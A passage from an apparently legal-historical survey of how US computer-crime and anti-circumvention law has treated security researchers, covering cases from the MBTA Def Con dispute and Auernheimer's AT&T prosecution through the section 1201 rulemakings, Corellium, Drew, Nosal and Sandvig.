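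The MBTA defended this reading by arguing that the statute covers chains of people and actions, such as a speaker telling an audience how to alter a ticket, a listener altering one, and the ticket deceiving a fare machine. It also argued that "transmission" includes speech, and that describing the method at a hacker conference amounted to inciting crime.

The students' lawyers based their answer on the wording of the statute. Paragraph (a)(5)(A) has a comma before "to a protected computer", so they read that phrase as applying to the transmission as well as to the damage. The comma would be a weak basis for a ruling, but their comparison with paragraph (a)(1), which deals with government secrets, was stronger. That paragraph punishes anyone who "communicates, delivers, transmits" such information "to any person not entitled to receive it", which shows that Congress used explicit wording when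 it wanted to restrict what people tell each other. The lawyers also submitted the government's concession in McDanel's case, and argued that a judge should avoid reading the law in a way that conflicts with the First Amendment.

By then the order was protecting very little. Def Con had distributed the slides before Woodlock ruled. Hofmann (2008) stated in *Declaration of Marcia Hofmann in Support of Defendants’ Response* that the MBTA had also put the slides and the confidential report into the public court file. The slides showed that each ticket carried a checksum, a number calculated from the other data so a machine can detect tampering, but they did not explain how to calculate it. The report contained details the students had never meant to publish. So the lawsuit probably revealed more about the MBTA's weaknesses than the talk would have. On 11 August the MBTA asked the court to limit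 the order to "non-public" information. It also suggested that the research might be a prank, and the students could not answer without risking a violation of the order.

On 19 August Judge George O'Toole dissolved the restraining order and refused the MBTA's request for a five-month injunction. According to EFF's account in Internet News' *Boston Transit hacking trio free to talk* (2008), he found that the agency was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the statute's ban on transmitting harmful programs did not cover talking to people at a conference. This early ruling did not finally decide the claim, and other judges could consider his reasoning but did not have to follow it.

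The MBTA had a better complaint about what the students might have done before the talk. It filed evidence that people had illegally used tickets linked to one pictured in the slides. If the students had ridden on altered tickets, the agency could have sued them for the fares without stopping them from speaking.

### Auernheimer and the open web address

McDanel and the MIT students faced legal action mainly for what they told people. Prosecutors charged Andrew Auernheimer over how he and a partner had obtained information, so his case bore more directly on the everyday work of testing websites.

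Chagares (2014), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer*, set out the undisputed facts. In 2010 AT&T was the only provider of mobile data for Apple's new iPad in the United States. Customers logged in with an e-mail address and a password, and AT&T filled in the e-mail address automatically to save them typing. Its server read the serial number of the iPad's SIM card, known as an ICC-ID, and sent the browser to a web address containing that number. The page that opened showed the matching customer's e-mail address and asked for the password.

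Daniel Spitler did not own an iPad, but he had bought an iPad SIM card, hoping to use AT&T's $30 unlimited data plan on another device. He found a web address in the iPad's operating system. The server at that address accepted only browsers identified as running on an iPad, so he changed his browser's "user agent", the text that tells a website which browser and device a visitor is using. The site then showed his own e-mail address. When he raised the serial number in the web address by one, it showed someone else's e-mail address.

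Spitler wrote a program, the "account slurper", to try one number after another and save each e-mail address that came back. Auernheimer, whom he knew only from online chat rooms, helped him improve it. The program collected about 114,000 addresses over a few days in early June. Auernheimer e-mailed journalists about the flaw, and AT&T fixed it as soon as some of them contacted the company. He also gave the full list to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a story with a few redacted examples.

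A grand jury in Newark, New Jersey, indicted Auernheimer for conspiring to violate paragraph (a)(2) of the CFAA and for identity fraud. Prosecutors raised the first charge to a felony by citing a New Jersey law against accessing a computer without authorization and then disclosing personal information from it. A jury convicted him on both counts in November 2012.

In March 2013 Judge Susan Wigenton sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to 41 months, the top of the federal sentencing guidelines range. The range depended heavily on AT&T's loss, which she put at $73,167, the cost of notifying customers by post. That loss raised his offence level from 12 to 20. At level 12, the range would have been 10 to 16 months. How a company notifies customers about its own flaw can therefore add years to the sentence of the person who found it.

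#### The prosecution's case

The government's *Brief for Appellee* (Fishman and Moramarco, 2013) rejected the claim that AT&T had made the addresses public. AT&T had designed its system to show each address only to the owner of the matching iPad. Spitler got other people's addresses by pretending to be on an iPad and then pretending to be its owner, which the brief compared to using somebody else's password. The brief cited a law review article in which Orin Kerr described posing as another user as one way to get past a restriction built into software. Kerr was by then one of Auernheimer's lawyers and argued his appeal.

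They also said it did not matter how weak AT&T's security was, or that Spitler had only typed into an address bar. Attackers can use web addresses to send database commands that make a server release its records, which is not ordinary browsing.

The defence had the stronger argument on serial numbers. Unlike passwords, which people choose and keep secret, AT&T's numbers ran in sequence, and nobody had told customers to protect them. The defence's argument on the user agent was weaker. Browsers routinely let people change the user agent, usually so that a page displays properly, but AT&T's server refused any browser that did not identify itself as an iPad. Whether that check counts as an access restriction or just a compatibility setting depends on why AT&T added it, which an outside visitor cannot know.

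Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others warned the court that security researchers commonly use techniques indistinguishable from Auernheimer's. The prosecutors replied that firefighters and burglars both break down doors, and that Auernheimer was not a researcher. His group, Goatse Security, took its name from an obscene website. He had written that its members' minds were "for rent" to any government, corporation or criminal organisation that would pay enough. He told Spitler that he would inform AT&T but did not. When a colleague asked about it, he wrote that he hoped the company would sue him. He called the data collection "theft" in e-mails to journalists, and he planned to use the publicity to sell the group's services. When FBI agents came to search his home, his laptop was running a command to erase its hard drive.

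This is good evidence about Auernheimer, and so is the number of addresses taken, since a handful would have proved the flaw. But it does not justify the reassurance that the prosecutors offered other researchers. Motive is no defence under paragraph (a)(2), so on the government's reading a well-meaning person who ran the same program would have committed the same offence. The brief quoted a definition under which a "gray hat", who breaks in without permission and then tells the company, is also acting illegally. Fishman and Moramarco wrote that they knew of no prosecution of a researcher who had followed "the rules of ethical hacking". McDanel may be a counterexample, since he was prosecuted even though he had warned Tornado before he told its customers.

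#### Reversal on venue

On 11 April 2014 the Third Circuit vacated Auernheimer's conviction because the government had tried him in the wrong state, New Jersey. The Constitution requires prosecutors to try a crime where the defendant committed it. The court held that a crime under paragraph (a)(2) is committed where someone accessed the computer or obtained the information. Spitler had been in San Francisco, Auernheimer in Arkansas, and AT&T's servers in Dallas and Atlanta. Nothing suggested that the Gawker reporter had been in New Jersey either.

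The government pointed out that about 4,500 of the addresses, some 4%, belonged to New Jersey residents. Chagares answered that Congress had defined this offence by what the offender does, not by how it affects the people whose information is taken, so the crime is complete even if the offender destroys the information unread. The government also suggested that the trial's location had helped Auernheimer because Newark was an easy commute for his Brooklyn lawyer, but the judges were not persuaded. Auernheimer had by then spent about a year in prison.

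The ruling limits prosecutors' freedom to choose a convenient court, which matters to anyone whose work reaches servers across the country. But the judges expressly declined to decide whether Spitler had accessed AT&T's server "without authorization", whether prosecutors could use the New Jersey statute to turn the charge into a felony, or whether the cost of the letters counted as a loss.

The court noted in a footnote that New Jersey's law required proof that someone had got past a password or another barrier in the software. It said it did not need to decide whether the program had done so, but it saw no evidence that it had. The program had "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published", the court wrote. Defence lawyers could quote the footnote in later cases, but it concerned state law, was not necessary to the decision and was not binding.

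### Aaron's Law

Congress had meanwhile considered clarifying what counts as unauthorized access, prompted by the case of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who was not testing security. Federal prosecutors had charged him under the CFAA and other laws for downloading millions of academic articles from the database JSTOR over MIT's network. He died by suicide in January 2013 while awaiting trial. That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill known as Aaron's Law. It would have removed "exceeds authorized access" from the statute and defined access without authorization as knowingly circumventing technological or physical measures meant to keep people out.

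The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have ended CFAA liability for merely breaking a website's terms of service. It would have done less for people who probe for flaws, because showing that a barrier is weak often means getting past it. Auernheimer's lawyers could have argued that AT&T's page had no barrier, and prosecutors would have answered that the user-agent check was one.

### The law in 2014

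Researchers who publicly described flaws were safer from CFAA claims in 2014 than in 2002. The Justice Department had abandoned the position that disclosure alone damages a computer, and a federal judge had found that a conference talk was probably not a transmission to a computer. Neither step bound other courts, though a company's lawyers would have had to explain why a new case was different. Companies could still bring copyright and trade-secret claims, and a researcher might give in to them quickly, as Lynn did when he settled.

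The law on finding flaws had changed much less. No appeals court had decided whether a person may change a number in a web address to see what a server returns, or how many times they could do so before it counted as theft. None of these cases had established that good faith was a defence, or that reporting a flaw to the company first would prevent a prosecution. *Van Buren* came seven years later, and the Justice Department's charging policy came eight years later.

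## Copyright exemptions for security research, 2006 to 2024

Every three years, researchers could ask the Librarian of Congress for a temporary exemption from section 1201's ban on circumvention. They obtained one for music CDs in 2006, one for video games in 2010 and a general one in 2015. They later persuaded the Librarian to drop some of the general exemption's conditions. The current exemption covers much of the research people do on products they have bought, but not sharing the tools they use.

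### How the rulemaking works

Congress first drafted section 1201 as a flat ban on circumvention. It added the rulemaking after critics warned that copyright owners might block access to works that people needed for education, scholarship and other lawful purposes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2006), which announced that year's exemptions, describes the rulemaking as a "fail-safe".

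The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, gathers the evidence and writes a recommendation. She must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and comment on its views, but need not follow them. The Librarian then issues the rule based on her recommendation. In the proceedings on security research, NTIA has repeatedly favoured a broader exemption than the Register recommended.

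The round that ended in 2024 took almost 17 months. The Copyright Office invited petitions in June 2023 and received 38 to renew existing exemptions and 11 for new or broader ones, which it sorted into seven classes (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Supporters and opponents filed written comments until March 2024, and the Office held three days of hearings in April. NTIA sent its views in September. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, delivered her recommendation on 18 October, and the new rule took effect ten days later.

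Petitioners have the burden of proof. They must show that the use they want to make of a work probably does not infringe copyright, and that the ban on circumvention is hindering that use or probably will within three years. An inconvenience isn't enough, and neither is speculation. The Register also weighs five factors set by Congress:

- how available copyrighted works are for use;
- how available they are for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
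- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value;
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

The last factor has allowed federal agencies to raise objections about road safety and pollution, which have little to do with copyright.

An exemption must also apply to "a particular class" of works. This was awkward for researchers, because security research is a purpose rather than a kind of work. Until 2006 the Register defined classes mainly by the works themselves, so an exemption helped everyone who used those works, for any reason. That year, film professors wanted to copy clips from DVDs for their lectures. The Register decided she could limit a class by who was using the works and why, which let her help the professors without exempting everyone who owned a DVD.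 Every security exemption since has relied on this approach.

Exemptions expire after three years, and before the 2018 round their supporters had to prove the whole case again each time. Critics of web-filtering software had held an exemption since 2000 that let them examine the programs' hidden lists of blocked sites, but they lost it in 2006 because they offered no new evidence. In the 2018 round, the U.S. Copyright Office introduced a quicker renewal process. A petitioner explains that the need continues, and the Register of Copyrights recommends renewal unless someone gives a substantial reason not to. This process applies only if the wording stays exactly the same, because the Office treats any change, whatever the reason for it, as a request for a new exemption (*Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Researchers must therefore assemble evidence again to remove even one condition from an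 exemption they already have.

### From music CDs to video games

In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs containing copy-protection software that made customers' computers less secure. Some discs used MediaMax, the SunnComm product that Halderman had studied two years earlier, and others used XCP, from First4Internet. The programs ended up on perhaps half a million computer networks. XCP included a rootkit, software that hides other software from the computer's user. The rootkit was meant to conceal the copy protection, but within days of its discovery people were also using it to hide malicious software.

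Halderman and Felten had known about problems with XCP for almost a month before the news broke. According to Freedom to Tinker, Felten's blog, they delayed publishing while they consulted lawyers, which left millions of consumers at risk for longer than necessary. The security company F-Secure also knew about the rootkit and had contacted Sony BMG and First4Internet about it on 4 October, about four weeks before the public heard of it. That private warning had not been enough to inform customers, so the researchers' silence probably mattered.

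A law clinic at Berkeley asked for an exemption on the two researchers' behalf (EFF, 2006). Copyright owners replied that subsection (j), the permanent exception for security testing, already allowed the work. The Register thought it might, but she wasn't sure and the problem was serious, so she recommended an exemption for circumvention "solely for the purpose of good faith testing, investigating, or correcting" the flaws, a phrase taken mostly from subsection (j).

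The 2006 exemption applied only to CDs whose protection measures "create or exploit security flaws". A researcher who bypassed the protection to look for a suspected flaw and found none might not have been covered.

For the next round, Halderman asked for an exemption covering recordings, films and literary works as well as video games. He had evidence only about two programs that checked whether a game disc was genuine. SafeDisc, made by Macrovision, had come with nearly every copy of Windows XP and Windows 2003. A flaw in it could give attackers complete control of a computer and may have affected almost a billion machines. The evidence on the other program, Sony's SecuROM, consisted largely of articles and class-action suits alleging that it was unsafe. Halderman argued that one good study could settle the matter, and that the ban on circumvention was part of the reason none existed.

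The objectors said that experts already found and fixed such flaws without difficulty, and that Microsoft had patched SafeDisc in 2007 without an exemption. But SafeDisc had been on the market for more than six years before a researcher found malicious software exploiting it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2010 that the research was probably fair use, because it did not exploit the creative side of a game and was unlikely to hurt sales. The Office also doubted that subsection (j) applied, because it concerns people seeking access to "a computer, computer system, or computer network", and someone examining a game disc in their own computer may not be seeking access to any of those.

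The Librarian granted the exemption for video games on personal computers and let the one for CDs lapse. The new text covered "testing for" flaws, so a researcher could qualify even if the suspected flaw did not exist. It also required researchers to use their results primarily to promote the security of a computer's owner or operator, and barred them from handling the results in a way that helped others infringe copyright or break the law. The exemption expired in 2012, and the Librarian's rule that year included no exemption for security research.

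### The general exemption of 2015

By 2014 software controlled cars, insulin pumps and household appliances. Academic researchers, who had previously requested exemptions for one product at a time, now petitioned for an exemption covering computer programs on every kind of device. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed wording that also covered databases and documentation, and that protected people who found, disclosed, criticised or taught about flaws. EFF filed a separate petition on cars, and a coalition of patients and researchers filed one on implanted medical devices.

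Manufacturers led the opposition this time. General Motors and John Deere filed objections, as did trade groups for carmakers, medical-device companies and software publishers. They argued that the permanent exceptions were enough, that many companies already authorised outside research, and that criminals could use published findings to attack cars and medical devices. They also wanted any exemption to require researchers to tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and give it time to fix the problem.

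Federal agencies disagreed about the exemption. The Department of Transportation worried that outsiders might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety, or how hard it is to fix cars already on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration also had serious reservations. NTIA wanted to exempt research on all programs, whatever device they ran on, and thought a reminder that other laws still applied would answer the other agencies' concerns.

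Maria Pallante, then the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the research was probably fair use, that digital locks had hindered it and that the permanent exceptions did not meet the need. But she made concessions to each objector. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2015) limits the exemption to consumer products (including voting machines), motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices and their monitors that no patient is using or will use. Pallante said the petitioners' evidence was mostly about products like these, and she did not want to cover nuclear power plants or air traffic control.

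She also delayed the exemption for a year, except for voting machines, so that other agencies could prepare. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, circumvent its locks solely for good-faith research, and work in a "controlled environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".

Pallante rejected the manufacturers' request on disclosure. She supported responsible disclosure but found opinion too divided to define it in a copyright rule. Researchers instead had to use what they learned "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or the people who use them. This requirement allows a researcher to publish without the manufacturer's consent, although someone who sold a flaw to criminals would clearly violate it.

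The most troublesome condition, which Pallante copied from subsection (j), was that the circumvention not violate "any applicable law", including the CFAA. A researcher who broke an unrelated rule, even by accident, would lose the exemption and could owe statutory damages. The condition also made the exemption, like subsection (j), depend on uncertain computer-crime law. After Auernheimer's case, for example, a researcher whose project involved changing numbers in a web address could not be sure of complying with the CFAA, and so could not be sure of the exemption.

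### Conditions removed in 2018 and 2021

Felten and Halderman petitioned again in 2017 to remove limits on the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office (2018) counted six disputed conditions: the list of devices, the "controlled environment" condition, and the requirements on lawful acquisition, sole purpose, use of the results and compliance with other laws.

Opponents defended all six. They said the existing text struck a fair balance, that the researchers were reading it unreasonably, and that a wider exemption would endanger public safety and national security. Makers of voting machines were particularly active, and a lawyer represented three of them at a hearing covered by CyberScoop. At the same hearing, Christian Troncoso of the Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that others who called themselves researchers might not be as careful as those in the room. That was a fair point, but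 the exemption had never covered people merely because they claimed to be researchers. Computer scientists Blaze and Heninger took no position on the petition but filed a comment disputing what two of the manufacturers, Dominion and Election Systems & Software, had said about the 2015 proceeding and the security of voting systems.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section was a more useful ally to the petitioners. It said many of the proposed changes would probably promote productive research. It supported ending the restriction to consumer devices and did not object to dropping the "controlled environment" condition, but it wanted the exemption to keep its reference to the CFAA.

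Karyn Temple, the Acting Register, removed the list of devices because researchers had now described many projects that it prevented. She also let researchers circumvent digital locks on systems that cannot be moved to a laboratory, such as the network that runs a building's heating and doors, if the owner or operator agreed. She no longer required the research environment to be "controlled", a word researchers had found ambiguous, but it still had to be designed to avoid harm.

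Temple left the other four conditions unchanged because she saw no proof that they had hindered lawful research. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by TLPC, the Colorado law clinic that worked on the petition, notes that she was not persuaded, in particular, by the case against requiring compliance with other laws. Proof that a condition hindered research is hard to produce because it means identifying projects that nobody carried out.

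The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) replaced the condition that research break no other law with a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws. A researcher who violates the CFAA can still face a CFAA claim, but no longer loses the copyright exemption as a result. Six parties had opposed changes in the 2021 round, arguing that the existing exemption already gave researchers enough room. The Justice Department had changed its position by then, and told the Office that people might avoid valuable research for fear that a minor or accidental violation of some unrelated law would expose them to heavy liability under the DMCA.

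Perlmutter, who became Register before that round ended, rejected the remaining requests. She thought it unnecessary to mention privacy research, because the definition of a security flaw was already broad enough to include it. She kept the condition on lawful acquisition. She also kept those on sole purpose and use of the results, again because there was no specific evidence that they did harm.

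In 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed the security exemption without changes but refused a separate one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*, the current exemption lasts until October 2027, and the Office has already opened the proceeding to decide what follows.

### Testing a purchased camera

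Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera and wants to check its firmware, the software built into the device. She connects her computer to the camera's memory chip. If the chip is unprotected, she can copy the firmware without circumventing any protection and does not need the exemption. If the manufacturer has encrypted the firmware or blocked the chip from being read, she has to bypass that protection, and section 1201 applies.

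The exemption should cover the researcher, because she acquired the camera lawfully and is looking for flaws in good faith. The manufacturer probably claims to license the firmware rather than sell it, but that does not matter because the exemption depends on how she got the device. This is an advantage over section 117 of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner of a copy of a program make certain further copies. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), Perlmutter noted, in a discussion of repair, that owning a device does not prove ownership of the software inside it.

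The researcher satisfies the condition about avoiding harm if she tests the camera on her workbench, away from anyone who relies on it. Testing one that guards a neighbour's house might not satisfy it. She can publish the flaw without first telling the manufacturer, though telling it would help to show good faith. Posting the complete decrypted firmware would be risky, because she is not allowed to use or keep the results in a way that makes infringement easier.

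If she finds a password in the firmware that opens the manufacturer's servers, the exemption would cover circumvention there only with the owner's or operator's permission, because she didn't acquire the servers. Logging in without permission could also violate the CFAA. The exemption doesn't cancel contracts, so the manufacturer can sue her for breach if the terms she accepted when she set up the camera's app forbid reverse engineering. The Office made the same point about mobile phones in 2010, when it said that a network could enforce its contract with a customer who unlocked a phone but could not use section 1201 to do so.

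### Why the exemption does not cover tools

The researcher probably wrote a program to extract the firmware, and other people may want it to check her results or test similar cameras. The Librarian cannot authorise her to share it, because no exemption covers the separate bans on tools. Only Congress can change this, so more evidence would not help a petitioner.

The limit has affected other exemptions too. In 2015 Pallante recommended letting vehicle owners bypass locks to repair their own cars and tractors, but she excluded mechanics working for them because offering to circumvent for others may violate the ban. Mobile phones were different only because Congress had passed a law in 2014 that let owners have someone else unlock them.

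The ban also covers making a tool, so it could in theory apply to a program that the researcher writes and never shares. A judge would have good reason to reject this reading, because most locks cannot be defeated by hand and the exemption would be nearly useless without such programs. The ban is a more serious problem when she wants to share her work. She can describe her method in a paper, and the Justice Department's position in Felten's case suggests that an ordinary scientific paper is not a tool, but each person who wants to repeat the work may have to write the program again. If she wanted to publish the code itself, she would have to judge whether it counted as a banned tool, because the exemption would not protect her.

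### Apple v. Corellium

In August 2019, Apple sued Corellium, a small Florida company that sold tools to researchers, over software that ran virtual iPhones on ordinary servers. Customers could stop a program while it was running, alter the core of Apple's iOS operating system, and watch the requests that programs made to that core, all of which is difficult on a real phone. They could not use the virtual iPhones to make calls.

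Apple claimed that Corellium had infringed its copyright by copying iOS. It also claimed that Corellium was violating section 1201 by trafficking in technology that bypassed the locks on iOS.

In December 2020 Judge Rodney Smith ruled that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, because Corellium had added features for studying the system and its product did not replace an iPhone. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in May 2023. It held that the product helped security researchers do work they could not easily do otherwise, and it saw little sign of harm to Apple's market. It sent back to the district court Apple's claims about its icons and wallpapers and about whether Corellium had helped its customers infringe. The opinion was unpublished, so later courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

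The fair-use ruling did not resolve the section 1201 claim. Smith held that a company may make fair use of a program and still be liable for the tools it uses or sells to access that program. The two sides also disagreed on whether there was anything to circumvent. Apple pointed to several checks that stop iOS from running on hardware Apple has not approved, while Corellium replied that Apple let anyone download the iOS files unencrypted. The companies settled the claim in August 2021, days before a scheduled trial that might have answered this question.

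The case therefore supports researchers on whether copying software to study its security is fair use, a question the Register had already answered in their favour. It gives them no ruling on tools. The security exemption could not have protected Corellium from Apple's trafficking claim, even if all its customers had qualified for it.

### Green v. Department of Justice

In July 2016, EFF sued the government on behalf of Green and Andrew Huang, an engineer, asking the court to strike down section 1201 altogether. The general exemption had been delayed for a year and did not take effect until that autumn. Green wanted to investigate the security of devices and publish a book explaining how to get past their protections. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit video protected by HDCP, and to publish the device's code. HDCP was the Intel system whose flaws Niels Ferguson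 had been afraid to describe in 2001.

Green and Huang argued that section 1201 violated the First Amendment in two ways. First, it prevented so much lawful expression, including fair use of works people had paid for, that the courts should strike it down entirely. Second, the rulemaking resembled a censorship board, because people needed an official's permission before they could make the films, write the books or do the research they planned. They also challenged the law as it applied to their own projects.

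Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the broad challenges in 2019 but let the narrower ones continue, and in 2021 he refused to block enforcement while the case went on. When Green appealed that refusal, the government conceded that his book would not violate the statute. The D.C. Circuit held in December 2022 that he therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution. Felten's suit had failed in 2001 for much the same reason.

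Huang's project was a clearer test because the government did not say it was lawful. The judges accepted that computer code can be expression, but said the statute restricted his code for its function, unlocking video. The government therefore needed to show only that the restriction served an important interest, preventing piracy, and did not burden much more speech than necessary, which the court thought it probably could. In the 2018 rulemaking, Temple rejected Huang's request for an exemption for HDCP, finding that it was too broad and that he had not shown in enough detail which uses would be lawful. NTIA, which often supported petitioners, also opposed the request.

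The plaintiffs then gave up their remaining individual claims so they could appeal the dismissal of the broad ones, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in August 2024. To strike down a whole statute for restricting too much speech, a court must find that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Section 1201 has many legitimate applications, such as stopping people from unlocking films they have not paid for, and much of the circumvention it forbids does not express anything. Even if the law went too far in some fair use cases, Green and Huang had not shown that there were enough of them to strike it down.

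The court also rejected the comparison with censorship. The Librarian makes general exceptions to a rule about conduct, which apply to everyone who meets the conditions, whereas a censor reviews a particular work and decides whether the public may see it. This argument is convincing about the form of the procedure but less so about its effects, since a researcher whose project falls outside every exemption may have to wait three years to ask again. Under the decision, that researcher can still argue that section 1201 is unconstitutional as applied to their own work, provided the government doesn't first concede that the work is legal.

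## How computer-crime law was narrowed, 2009 to 2026

The copyright exemptions do not protect anyone from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service violated that act, because Congress had left the question open. Nearly every website has such terms, and researchers often break them, for example by opening test accounts under false names or sending automated queries. If doing so counts as using the site "without authorization", or as exceeding authorized access, they commit a federal crime as soon as they obtain information, even by loading a page. Between 2009 and 2021, American judges mostly rejected this reading of the act. In 2022 the Justice Department narrowed its use of the act further, but through a policy it can withdraw. A few European countries have written a defence for researchers into their statutes.

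### United States v. Drew

In September 2006, according to a federal indictment, Lori Drew of O'Fallon, Missouri, and others created a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy, "Josh Evans". They used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter. In October, "Josh" told Megan the world would be better without her. She killed herself the same day.

MySpace kept its members' data on servers in Los Angeles County, and federal prosecutors there charged Drew under paragraph (a)(2) of the CFAA. They conceded that the access was unauthorized only because the profile broke MySpace's terms, which banned false information and photographs posted without the subject's consent. The jury acquitted Drew of the felony version of the offence, which required proof that she had used the site to inflict emotional distress, but convicted her of the misdemeanour, which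 required only the unauthorized access.

In August 2009, Judge George Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California threw out the convictions in *United States v. Drew*. He first agreed with the government's reading of the statute's words, under which a website's owner may decide who can use the site and on what conditions, and may announce those conditions in its terms. Most courts that had considered the point had agreed, though almost always in civil suits.

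Drew won on constitutional grounds instead. A criminal statute must make clear to ordinary people what it forbids and must give police and prosecutors some guidelines, and Wu held that a crime defined by terms of service met neither requirement. People who break a contract expect a lawsuit at worst. MySpace's terms banned chain letters and gambling, among many other things, and the company could change them by posting a notice. It also kept the right to decide what content was prohibited, so it would in effect have been writing criminal law. A parent who asked neighbours on MySpace to buy Girl Scout cookies would have been a criminal, and so would Megan, who was under the minimum age of 14. A MySpace executive testified that there was no way to tell how many of the site's 400 million profiles broke the rules.

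The decision had less effect on civil suits, because Wu objected to vague criminal laws and had accepted that a website's terms can define authorization. He also thought the felony version of the offense was clear enough, since it requires a further crime or civil wrong. On his reasoning, prosecutors could still charge someone who broke a website's terms to do something else unlawful.

### United States v. Nosal

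After leaving Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, David Nosal persuaded some former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They logged in to a confidential database with their own passwords, downloaded names and contact details, and passed them to him. Korn/Ferry let them use the database but forbade them to disclose its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal under paragraph (a)(4) with helping them to exceed their authorized access with intent to defraud.

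In April 2012, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of those charges by nine votes to two. In *United States v. Nosal*, Kozinski (2012) held that a person "exceeds authorized access" by violating restrictions on access to information, but not by violating restrictions on its use. Nosal's colleagues had permission to open the database, so they had not exceeded their access, regardless of how they used the contents.

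Much of the argument concerned the word "so" in the act's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as "in that manner", which would cover any condition an employer had set. Kozinski thought this put too much weight on a two-letter word. He also showed that the word could serve a narrower purpose. If a company lets staff view a database on screen but blocks copying, an employee who defeats the block is entitled to the information but not entitled "so" to obtain it.

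Kozinski was more worried about how the government's reading would affect everyone else. Congress had provided a single definition for the whole act, including paragraph (a)(2), which does not require fraud. The government's reading would therefore make it a federal crime for employees to do sudoku at work against company policy, or for dating-site users to lie about their looks. The government said it would not prosecute trivial cases. Kozinski answered that "we shouldn't have to live at the mercy of our local prosecutor", and cited Drew's case as a reason to doubt the government's assurance.

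Judge Barry Silverman, dissenting, wrote that the case had nothing to do with sudoku. He argued that the indictment described theft from an employer by people who knew they were breaking the rules, and that paragraph (a)(4) applies only to those who intend to defraud. He compared them to a bank teller, who may handle the bank's money but not take it. He would have left the question of harmless users until one was actually prosecuted. Judges are normally right to wait, but the court could not easily have read the definition broadly for Nosal and narrowly for the next defendant.

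*Nosal* went further than *Drew* because the court interpreted the statute itself, so companies in the western states could not use the broad reading in civil suits either. But the line between access and use is easy to blur, because a website's owner can write almost any rule as a condition of access, such as a ban on entering the site to test it. Kozinski described hacking as getting around technological barriers, which suggests that a written rule is not enough, but he did not make this part of his holding. A jury later convicted Nosal over a different episode, in which former employees had used a current employee's password, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that conviction in 2016.

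The appeals courts for the Second and Fourth Circuits also read the phrase narrowly, while those for the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh let a person's purpose or an employer's policy determine whether access was lawful.

### Sandvig v. Barr

Researchers brought the next important case themselves. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites, including LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to post fake jobs, create fake applicants, and compare where the applicants appeared in the results. They would say in each posting that the job or applicant was not real, and would pay any fee a site charged. But the sites' terms prohibited fake accounts, and there is no obvious way to run the experiment without them.

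Wilson and Mislove, with three other plaintiffs, sued the government in June 2016, arguing that the CFAA violated the First Amendment if it made their research a crime. The government replied that they had no real reason to fear prosecution. Felten's suit over his music-watermark paper had failed on that ground in 2001, and Matthew Green's request for protection for his book failed on it in 2022. Wilson and Mislove overcame this objection because the government would not say that their work was legal. The head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section testified that he did not expect a prosecution on such facts, but that one was not "impossible".

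In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who is entitled to enter. The government had argued that a homepage notice making further access conditional on a single term of service would be a sufficient barrier. Bates thought this risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". He also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly for similar reasons.

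Because the judge had ruled that the research was not a crime, he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected it, and he dismissed the case as moot. The researchers still had no order preventing the Justice Department, which disagreed with his ruling, from prosecuting them. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, they appealed for that reason and dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*.

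Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get past a check on another job site, and Bates did not decide whether doing so again would be a crime. He also left open whether a company could end someone's authorization with a cease-and-desist letter. His test suits an audit of a website's behaviour better than a test of its security. Wilson and Mislove could do their work with accounts that anyone could open, but someone checking whether a password system works may have to get past it.

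### Van Buren v. United States

An acquaintance who was cooperating with the FBI offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate, supposedly to find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search in a law-enforcement database using his own valid login, although his department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under paragraph (a)(2), and the Eleventh Circuit, one of the courts that read the act broadly, upheld the conviction.

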